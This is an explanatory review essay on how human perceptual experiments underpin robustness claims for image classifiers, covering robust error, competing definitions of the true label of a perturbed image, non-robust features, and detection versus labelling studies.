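# Human perceptual experiments as the ground truth for model robustness claims

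## What a robustness claim assumes about people

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter. Researchers have studied this property most closely in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The standard for whether a change to a picture should matter comes from people, not from the model. Researchers test viewers, use a distance formula fitted to viewers' judgements, or assume what viewers would say.

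In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, in whichever direction increased the model's error. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. A deliberate change like this is called a perturbation, and an input designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Such small shifts can change the label because an image contains many thousands of values and the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, shifts of size ε that all push the output the same way move it by ε × m × n.

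Goodfellow and colleagues' first argument that "gibbon" is the model's mistake rests on the precision of digital images and does not mention people. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, and it makes no sense for a classifier to react to differences that the camera or the file would discard. The panda perturbation is so small that a standard 8-bit PNG file could not store it, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

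The argument from storage precision is good, but it applies only to very small perturbations. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They shifted pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 64 times the storage step, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. Storage precision can't explain why those answers are mistakes. A footnote gives a different reason: each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and human observers read the altered digits without difficulty. Calling the model wrong therefore depends on what people can read, as it does for the perturbations in common use today.

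### Distances, budgets and certificates

A robustness claim has to state how large a change the model withstands, which requires a way to measure the distance between two images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of four pixels, the perturbation (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.2. The perturbation (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 size but twice the ℓ∞ size.

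The largest permitted distance is the budget, written ε, and an image's permitted region is every input within that distance of it. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 (*VanillaBench*, 2026). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting all of them by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. A claim that a model is robust on CIFAR-10 therefore means little without the distance and the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, includes both in the specification and adds that neither distance is a perfect model of human perception.

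Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and everywhere in their permitted regions. Researchers cannot test every point in a region, so they run attacks, which are search procedures for a perturbation that changes the label, and count the images on which every attack fails. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where these did not (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

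A certificate is a proof that a model's output does not change anywhere in a permitted region, so the share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, discuss an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the classifier gives the correct label and keeps it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof does not show that a person would still read the same digit throughout the region, and Tramèr and colleagues found regions where people would not.

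### The premise inside the robust error

The usual measure of failure is the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy. For a classifier f and a budget ε it is

robust error = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

Here x is a test image, y is its label and Δ is a perturbation. The expression in braces is 1 if the classifier's answer on the altered image differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum gives the value for the worst perturbation within the budget, and E is the average over test images.

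The label y belongs to x. Nobody has labelled x + Δ. Let O stand for the oracle, meaning whatever supplies the correct label of any input, in practice usually a group of people (how it earns that role is the subject of the next section). A measure that consulted the oracle about the altered image would count 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ O(x + Δ) }. To be sure that both measures give the same number, one needs

O(x + Δ) = O(x) = y, for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

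A robustness claim implicitly assumes that every perturbation within the budget ε leaves the oracle's label unchanged. The budget must therefore be smaller than the distance from x to the nearest image that people would label differently, and the same ε must satisfy this for every test image.

The premise is appealing largely because it is convenient. Human labels cost money, a permitted region contains far too many images to label, and an attack may generate new ones at every step. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, where the standard measure scores each altered image against the label of its starting point. Adversarial training, the most common defence, also relies on the premise, because it teaches the model to give perturbed images their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic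 labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

Some papers state this premise explicitly. Tramèr and colleagues name it as the assumption behind the standard definition. Elsayed and colleagues say they assume that their small perturbations do not change the true class. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a model that evaluates medical scans, includes an explicit requirement on what human observers perceive. The premise may still be false, but stating it makes it possible to test.

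If the premise can fail, a perturbed image may fall into any of four cases.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their label** | Correct, and scored as correct | Sensitivity error, scored as an error |
| **People change their label** | Invariance error, scored as correct | Possibly correct, scored as an error |

In a sensitivity error, such as the panda case, the model changes its answer although the oracle's label stays the same. In an invariance error, the model keeps its answer although the oracle's label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to only 20 pixels, while overly invariant models still answer "3". A robustness claim assumes that the oracle's label never changes. When it does change, the standard formula counts every invariance error as a success and counts a model that correctly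 follows the change as a failure.

Attacks within a standard budget can change an image enough that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, a record at the time, then examined the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images. By the team's criterion, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, roughly 280 images, most of the human labellers chose the same label as the classifier, but the benchmark counted that answer as an error. Without the 727 images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49%.

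Three labellers from the research team are a weak substitute for an oracle, so the exact count deserves little weight. The study also could not find invariance errors, because it examined only images on which the model had changed its answer, and the attacks that produced them search only for such images.

A model can keep its label through much larger changes than one that turns a 3 into a 5. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for large perturbations that don't change the model's correct answer, and produced CIFAR-10 images that look like coloured noise, yet the classifier keeps the original label with nearly full confidence. These images don't meet the definition used by Tramèr and colleagues, which requires people to assign a different label rather than none. They also don't refute any published robustness figure, because their ℓ2 distance from the originals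 is about 16, far beyond the standard budget of 0.5.

They bear on the premise only indirectly. Borji used a second, independently trained classifier as a proxy for people, backed by a pilot with five participants. At that distance, the second classifier still recognised 48.5% of Borji's images but only about 15% of images with random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 size, so distance alone did not determine how recognisable an image was. Borji insists that human recognition must be measured and cannot be inferred from the size of the perturbation.

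Even where the premise holds, robust accuracy measures a model's behaviour only near the test images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers with robust accuracies of 42% to 62% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They generated 1,008 images, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently, and asked sixty participants to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

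The first of those figures sounds worse than it is. The two models always give opposite answers and the participant has to side with one of them, so the models' average agreement with participants is 50% by construction. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models can therefore still draw category boundaries where people do not.

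### Three readings of "should not matter"

So far, "should not matter" has meant three different things. The strictest meaning is that people cannot see the change. A looser one is that they see it but still give the same label. The third, which applies to models that have no labels to predict, is that people still prefer the same response.

Gilmer and colleagues call the first two "indistinguishable" and "content-preserving" perturbations. They illustrate the second with someone who streams a boxing match illegally and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping or an added border if they can still watch the fight, so the streamer needs to preserve the content but has no reason to hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes and did not find a compelling one.

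If viewers can't tell two pictures apart, they have no basis for labelling them differently, so an imperceptible change also preserves the label. But a change can preserve the label and still be visible. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations of 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, large enough for people to notice but small enough, in their judgement, that a viewer with unlimited time would name the same class. The permitted region also doesn't match the set of changes people can't see. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most pictures, a large one in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, as Gilmer and colleagues note. A model can have a certificate for its permitted region and still fail on that shift.

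The third reading is needed for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's responses. Any reader will notice that a response has been reworded, and the response has no class label to preserve. The change must instead be preference-preserving, meaning that it does not alter which of two responses people should prefer.

### Experiment, fitted distance or assumption

The most direct support for the premise comes from experiments with viewers. Many of these experiments use a two-alternative forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one of two answers on every trial, even when unsure. Others measure the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that viewers detect at a set rate above chance. These tasks suit different readings of the premise. Asking "cat or dog?" tests whether viewers still give the image the same label, while asking "same or different?"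 tests whether they can see the change.

Visibility thresholds also vary with the image. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives the classical approximation, a form of Weber's law, in which the threshold grows in proportion to signal strength, plus a term for weak signals. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same maximum change at every pixel, so a change of size ε may be easy to see in one part of an image and invisible in another.

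A second kind of support replaces ℓ2 or ℓ∞ with a distance fitted to human judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) uses 484,000 judgements, most of them on which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original, to calibrate distances computed from neural network features. The result is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). The paper illustrates the problem with ℓ2 using blur, which changes a picture's appearance a great deal but leaves it only a small ℓ2 distance from the original. A fitted distance extrapolates from the collected judgements to images nobody has judged, so the support it gives depends on how well it predicts what people would say about those images.

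The third kind is assumption. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) capped its main experiments at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale because viewers would see such a change as slight noise, "if perceived at all". That may well be right for most photographs, but assumptions about visibility have a poor record for attacks that drop the pixel budget and alter colours or textures instead. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed the literature on such attacks and found many papers with no check of image quality, others with only automated measures, and several with human raters but without safeguards such as attention checks or a sample size calculation. They then showed images from six of these attacks to 346 participants, and none of the six met their standard for going unnoticed.

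## Who decides the correct label of an altered image

The correct label of an altered image could be defined in at least four ways. The carried-over label is the label of the original image. The fresh label is the one a person gives the altered image when viewing it without time pressure. The panel label is the one most members of a group give the altered image. The fourth option is a fact that doesn't depend on viewers, such as a biopsy result or whether a number is prime.

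The carried-over, fresh and panel labels agree on most lightly perturbed photographs, so it rarely matters there which one a researcher means. But any two of them can disagree.

| Candidates | A case on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Carried-over label, fresh label | Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat so that it looks more like a dog even on long viewing. The carried-over label is still "cat". |
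| Carried-over label, panel label | On roughly 280 of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, most labellers rejected the original label and agreed with the classifier. |
| Fresh label, panel label | In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which had no time limit, participants departed from the majority of the other viewers on about one trial in seven. |
| Carried-over label, fact | Someone alters the number 91, which is not prime, to 97, which is. The label "not prime" carries over and is now false. |
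| Fresh label, fact | Someone retouches a scan to hide a tumour. A careful reader sees healthy tissue, but the biopsy still shows cancer. |
| Panel label, fact | Nine people out of ten judge that 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13. |

Altering 91 to 97 changes the correct answer because the question is now about a different number. Retouching a scan does not change the patient's condition, so the correct diagnosis stays the same.

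### The argument that people can be wrong

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples can fool people by showing them images briefly. If the correct label were whatever people answer, no answer could be wrong, so people could not be fooled. Elsayed and colleagues argue against that definition.

1. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake.
2. A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, and on some tasks the correct answer clearly does not come from people. Whether a number is prime is one of them.
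3. Suppose that a mistake were instead a departure from what people answer. People's answers cannot depart from themselves, so nobody could ever make an adversarial example for people.
4. Whether images can fool people is a matter for experiment, and a definition should not settle it in advance.
5. The correct label is therefore not, by definition, whatever people answer.

Elsayed and colleagues don't state step 4, but the argument depends on it. They argue similarly that adversarial examples need not be imperceptible. A perturbation that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives, so requiring imperceptibility would again rule out fooling people.

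Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Although a person's answer cannot differ from itself, it can differ from other people's answers, or from the same person's answer after a longer look. The argument rules out only the view that whatever a viewer says at that moment is correct. Hurried answers can still be judged against the panel label or the fresh label.

The experiment relies on human judgement twice. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean original. They assume that altering the image has not changed its true class, because viewers with no time limit generally still name the original class, and they invite readers to check the pictures themselves. They have shown that people who see an image only briefly can make mistakes, as judged by what people answer when they have time to look.

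Nothing settles whether a grid of pixel values is a cat in the way that arithmetic settles whether 97 is prime. Elsayed and colleagues write that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that it is "philosophically difficult" to say what the real class is when the picture doesn't show a real object.

Elsayed and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cat photograph, not used in their experiment, that already looked a little like a dog. Changing each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the limit RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, made it look more like a dog. If an unhurried viewer now answers "dog", either the change fooled the viewer, as keeping the original label implies, or it turned the picture into a picture of a dog, as relabelling the image implies. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to fool unhurried people will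 first need a better source of ground truth than human labelling, but they do not propose one.

### Formal definitions on a two-pixel picture

Learning theorists have met the same choice in the form of competing definitions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what they compare the model's answer with. Let h be the model, c the function that gives the true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one. An attack succeeds under each definition if

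- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some x′ within the budget succeeds. The corrupted-instance risk is the robust error from the previous section, which uses the label carried over from the original image. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires that a perturbation leave the true label unchanged to count as adversarial.

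These definitions differ even for a picture of two pixels. Each pixel is either inked or blank, and all four possible pictures are equally likely. The true label is "full" if both pixels have ink and "not full" otherwise, and the attacker may change one pixel. One model always gives the true label, and the other always answers "not full".

| Adversarial risk | Always correct | Always "not full" |
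|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 3/4 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Error region | 0 | 3/4 |
| Label-preserving changes only | 0 | 1/4 |

Changing one pixel can make the full picture not full, and can make either half-inked picture full. The correct model rightly changes its answer each time, but both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as failure on three of the four pictures. The constant model never changes its answer, so its prediction-change risk is zero. Its corrupted-instance risk is 1/4 because it already mislabels the full picture. Under the error-region definition, the attacker can also fill in either half-inked picture, which the model still labels "not full". These two cases are the only invariance errors, and the label-preserving filter discards both.

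So under the definition behind most benchmarks, a model that ignores its input has a lower risk than a model that is never wrong. The example is contrived, because one pixel is half the picture and the budget is therefore large enough to change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions under which their three definitions agree. The model must classify the original input x correctly, and every x′ within the budget must have the same true label as x, which they call "truth proximity". Robust error assumes the second condition. Diochnos and colleagues accept that this condition can hold for images that look alike to people, but not that it holds for classification problems in general.

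The gap can be large even when the model has learned something sensible. "Full" is a conjunction, a rule that gives yes only if all its conditions hold, and Diochnos and colleagues prove results for longer conjunctions on random strings of bits. If the true rule has 4 conditions and the learned rule has 100, then by their formulas an attacker needs at most 5 bit changes on average to make the model wrong, but about 50 to change its answer. The model therefore looks very robust if only changes in its answer are counted. The attacker can make it wrong by satisfying the four conditions of the true rule, which changes the correct answer to yes while the model still answers no.

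Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and treat the others as approximations for when nobody knows the true label of the altered input. That is usually the case for pictures, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) points out that the error-region definition needs the true label of every input in the permitted region. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers have studied this definition much less than the one that needs only the labels of the test points. When c is a conjunction, anyone can evaluate it on any input, but for photographs somebody still has to choose what c is, and the mathematics works equally well for any of the four candidates.

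### One true label and fifty-one opinions

All these definitions also assume that an input has a single true label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested how well this assumption fits unaltered images. They recruited 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. Participants had no time limit but were asked to be quick as well as accurate. After removing 14 people who failed attention checks, the team had 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how the answers for each image were spread over the classes.

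People disagree about how to label some images. The "true" label in a standard dataset is either the most common human answer or a decision by the dataset's creators, and Peterson and colleagues argue that training on it alone is optimal only if every other class has zero probability. The disagreement is useful information for training. Networks trained on the full set of human answers classified unfamiliar kinds of photographs, such as zebras whose correct label was "horse", slightly more accurately than networks trained on single labels (51.4% against 49.4%). They also resisted adversarial attacks better.

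The split in viewers' votes determines how many of them must change their answers before an image's majority label changes. Suppose that 26 of 51 viewers call one picture a cat and 25 call it a dog, while all 51 call another picture a cat. Both enter the test set as "cat". A perturbation that switches one viewer's answer from "cat" to "dog" would change the first picture's label, but the second would keep its label even if 25 viewers switched. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that the model gets wrong while the original label remains the most probable one. Under that definition, the change to the second picture would count as label-preserving even though nearly half the viewers changed their answers.

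CIFAR-10 probably overstates how often people disagree about photographs. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly because its tiny images produce varied answers, and they note that people make few errors on sharp pictures with distinct classes. But some disagreement remains even when people are certain. In Reznik and colleagues' study, participants also rated their confidence, and the answers they marked as certain matched the majority of the other nine viewers only about 93% of the time. Those images were synthetic and designed to make classifiers disagree, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, but it does mean that one confident, unhurried person is a less reliable source of labels than a panel.

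### Predictive patterns that people do not use

A more radical view is that people should not be the standard at all, because models may be responding to real information that people miss. Its main evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

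E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it predict a different one.

To test whether classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

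With randomly chosen targets, the new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier relying on visible shapes would learn to be systematically wrong. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because training for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict equally well, and people decide which changes count as small.

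This is strong evidence against the idea that classifiers react to meaningless noise, but it does not show that "gibbon" was a correct answer to the perturbed panda. The test scores measure agreement with labels that people assigned, so human labels remain the standard even here. And a feature that is informative about ordinary photographs stops being informative once someone has manipulated it.

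Non-robust features also do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs". *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a model even without an attacker.

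The view is more convincing when the label is meant to record something other than appearance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained only on the apparently mislabelled images reached 59% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia test, where guessing gives 50%. People cannot see the patterns these classifiers learned, but a radiologist who dismissed them for that reason would lose diagnostic information.

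The information is fragile, however. Mouton and colleagues tested models on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions. On the tissue images, a normally trained model's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while that of a model trained to resist perturbations fell from 76% to 46%.

### Real features, artefacts and what a picture is for

It is also unclear how invisible these patterns really are. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that a single perturbation looks like noise because each network contributes its own noise and captures only part of the relevant shape. For each of 200 photographs they therefore averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed from 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. They showed participants only the averaged perturbation, scaled up to be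 visible, and asked which of 20 classes the original photograph belonged to. Participants were right 80.7% of the time, where guessing gives 5%. (That average leaves out the best and worst scorer in each group of twelve.)

Participants recognised the original class. These attacks aimed for any wrong answer, and the averaged perturbation resembles a negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. It suggests that attacks weaken cues that people also use, but it is not evidence for the classifier's new label.

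Attacks aimed at a specific class sometimes add features of that class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. When an image of a hen was pushed towards "cock", the hen gained a larger, redder comb, and a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and bolder stripes. They suggest this partly explains the result by Ilyas and colleagues, because the relabelled images may contain recognisable traces of their new class.

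The explanation is plausible but has little support. The 80.7% comes from the masking effect, while the relabelling experiment used targeted attacks. Menn and colleagues show examples of targeted attacks but report no recognition test for them. Ilyas and colleagues also took their perturbations from a single network rather than averaging over hundreds. In the hen example, if the perturbation adds features that people use to recognise a cock, the label "hen" carried over from the original image becomes doubtful by the human standard, without any appeal to invisible features.

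*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that "signal or noise" is a false choice, because a predictive pattern may also be an artefact. A lens flare, for example, reveals where the light source is, but it comes from the lens rather than the scene. Non-robust features could likewise be by-products of how neural networks process images, or they could be real properties that people cannot see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most humans.

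To tell the two apart, Buckner proposes, among other things, checking whether the same feature turns up under very different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made images that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained several kinds of model on them. With ordinary training on labels, the non-robust images gave 65% of the accuracy of full images. With a diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring noisy images, they gave 14%, while the robust images gave 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That counts towards Buckner's artefact reading, although the features came from classifiers trained on labels, which may have favoured training on labels in the comparison.

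Buckner also holds that whether something is an artefact depends on what the image is for. If a film director adds lens flares on purpose, they are part of the picture. An adversarial image usually has no purpose except to make people and networks disagree, so there is usually no fact about what it really depicts. If so, a perturbed cat photograph has no correct label for people to get wrong, and choosing between the carried-over, fresh and panel labels means choosing what the model is supposed to do.

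Medical scans are different because their labels can be checked against the patient's actual condition, for example with a biopsy. Even so, the biopsy result may be too demanding a standard for an altered scan. If someone edits a tumour out of the scan, the answer "healthy" is false, but the image may no longer contain any evidence of the tumour for a model or a radiologist to find.

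## Noticing a change versus giving a different answer

Noticing a change to a picture (detection) and giving the picture a different label (labelling) are separate outcomes. A viewer may do either one alone, both, or neither.

| | Viewers keep their label | Viewers change their label |
|---|---|---|
| **Viewers don't notice** | The panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" | Two nearly identical drawings on either side of the line between "duck" and "rabbit" |
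| **Viewers notice** | A photograph of a car with frost added | A handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to 20 pixels |

Robust error is based on the premise that people give an input the same label after it is perturbed, which concerns only the columns of this table. Researchers often defend this premise by claiming that the perturbation is imperceptible, which concerns the rows.

### How experimenters measure detection

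In a yes/no detection task, viewers see one picture at a time and say whether it is altered. A hit is the answer "altered" to an altered picture, and a false alarm is the same answer to an untouched one. The hit rate means little by itself, since a viewer who calls every picture altered scores 100%. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

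d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. With 60% hits and 40% false alarms, the two values are 0.25 and −0.25, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. A d′ of 0 means that viewers can't tell altered pictures from untouched ones at all. Viewers with very different hit rates can have the same d′:

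| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 22% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 78% | 0.5 |

All three are equally good at telling the pictures apart. They differ only in how readily they answer "altered".

A forced choice largely removes this difference. The viewer sees an altered and an untouched picture together and must say which is altered, so caution no longer lowers the score. For a viewer with no preference for either position, the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 0.5 gives about 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

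The advantage of a forced choice disappears if viewers may decline to choose. *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack confined to a small patch of the image, includes a test with 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning. They saw pairs of images and could answer that the left, the right, both or neither had been altered. They picked out the new attack's patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older method. The contrast between the methods is convincing, but the 4.2% rate does not establish that the patches are invisible. Participants with a faint suspicion could answer "neither", whereas in a forced choice the same suspicions might have produced a score above 50%.

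Experimenters usually repeat the test at several perturbation sizes and plot the responses against size as a psychometric curve. A detection curve rises as the perturbation grows, while a labelling curve falls from the accuracy on untouched pictures towards chance. If the detection curve rises at smaller sizes than the labelling curve falls, then at sizes in between, viewers see the change and still give the original label.

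The experiment's design affects both curves. Borji's protocol for measuring a labelling curve never shows a participant the same picture at two perturbation sizes, because someone who has seen the clear version may recognise the degraded one from memory. It also includes a "cannot tell" option, so participants who no longer recognise anything don't have to name a class.

### Perturbed birds and faces

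Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how visible commonly used perturbation budgets are with a yes/no detection survey of 330 people recruited online. Each participant judged ten bird photographs in five versions, one untouched and four perturbed with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Before starting, participants saw examples of a strong and a weak perturbation next to untouched pictures.

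Participants mostly missed the smallest perturbations, but they detected those of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time. How well they could tell perturbed pictures from untouched ones also depends on the false-alarm rate, which Redgrave and Czajka plot without calculating d′. An 80% hit rate would give a d′ of about 1.7 if participants also flagged 20% of the untouched pictures, but about 1.1 if they flagged 40%. The design may have made detection easier than it would be in practice, because participants saw five versions of each bird and could compare them from memory.

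Detection also varies with the pictures and the attack. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes perturbations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's photographs, and tests their visibility on 30 pairs of original and perturbed faces per budget. Participants performed at chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. These figures are shares of correct answers, so they are not directly comparable with the bird survey's hit rates. Even so, they are a reason not to treat 8/255 as visible or invisible in general.

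Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. That objection is reasonable if a human operator is watching for tampering, but it doesn't challenge the premise of the robust error, because participants never said what the pictures showed. A labelling test on these pictures would also be difficult with ordinary participants, because few people could name the 200 bird species shown, even in untouched pictures.

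### Labels for speckled digits

An early labelling experiment shows how easily the two measures are confused. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a classifier of MNIST digits by turning a small number of pixels fully on. The classifier gave the wrong digit they had chosen 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed about 4% of an image's 784 pixels on average. To check that people could still read the results, they asked 349 participants recruited online whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one.

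| Samples | Seen as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Above 14.29% of pixels changed | not reported | 71% |

A group of 74 participants judged the untouched digits, and 184 judged digits with varying numbers of altered pixels. In a further test, 203 participants judged digits whose altered pixels changed by varying amounts. They named 95% of these correctly overall, but about 90% when the pixels changed by the full range from black to white. (The groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

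Papernot and colleagues write that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", citing as evidence that people still classify the digits correctly. But no participant had to say whether a digit looked altered. At the 14.29% threshold, the attack has changed 112 pixels, and the published pictures show obvious specks around the digits. The experiment does support the claim in the paper's abstract, which is about how people label the digits.

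Even the claim that digits altered below the threshold keep their labels holds only on average. Participants misread about 10% of these digits, compared with about 5% of the untouched ones, so some had probably become harder to read or had started to look like another digit. The average accuracy of 90% doesn't show which digits these were, but robust error is calculated as if every altered digit kept its label.

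### A definition that requires both

Fazlija and colleagues keep the two measures apart in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, which is an altered image with no limit on pixel distance. It must meet three conditions:

- People's most common label for the altered image is the same as for the original.
- The model gives a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified the altered image looks differs from their average rating of original images by no more than a tolerance Δ.

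Their experiment tests the last condition. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 images altered by one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between samples of participants.

Fazlija and colleagues also explain the flaw in a common statistical shortcut, which is to declare an attack imperceptible when the ratings of real and altered images do not differ significantly. A study with very few participants would find no significant difference for almost any attack. They therefore use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap between the ratings is larger than 0.2 and rejects it only if the data show that the gap is smaller. With this test, a small study makes it harder to show that an attack is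 imperceptible.

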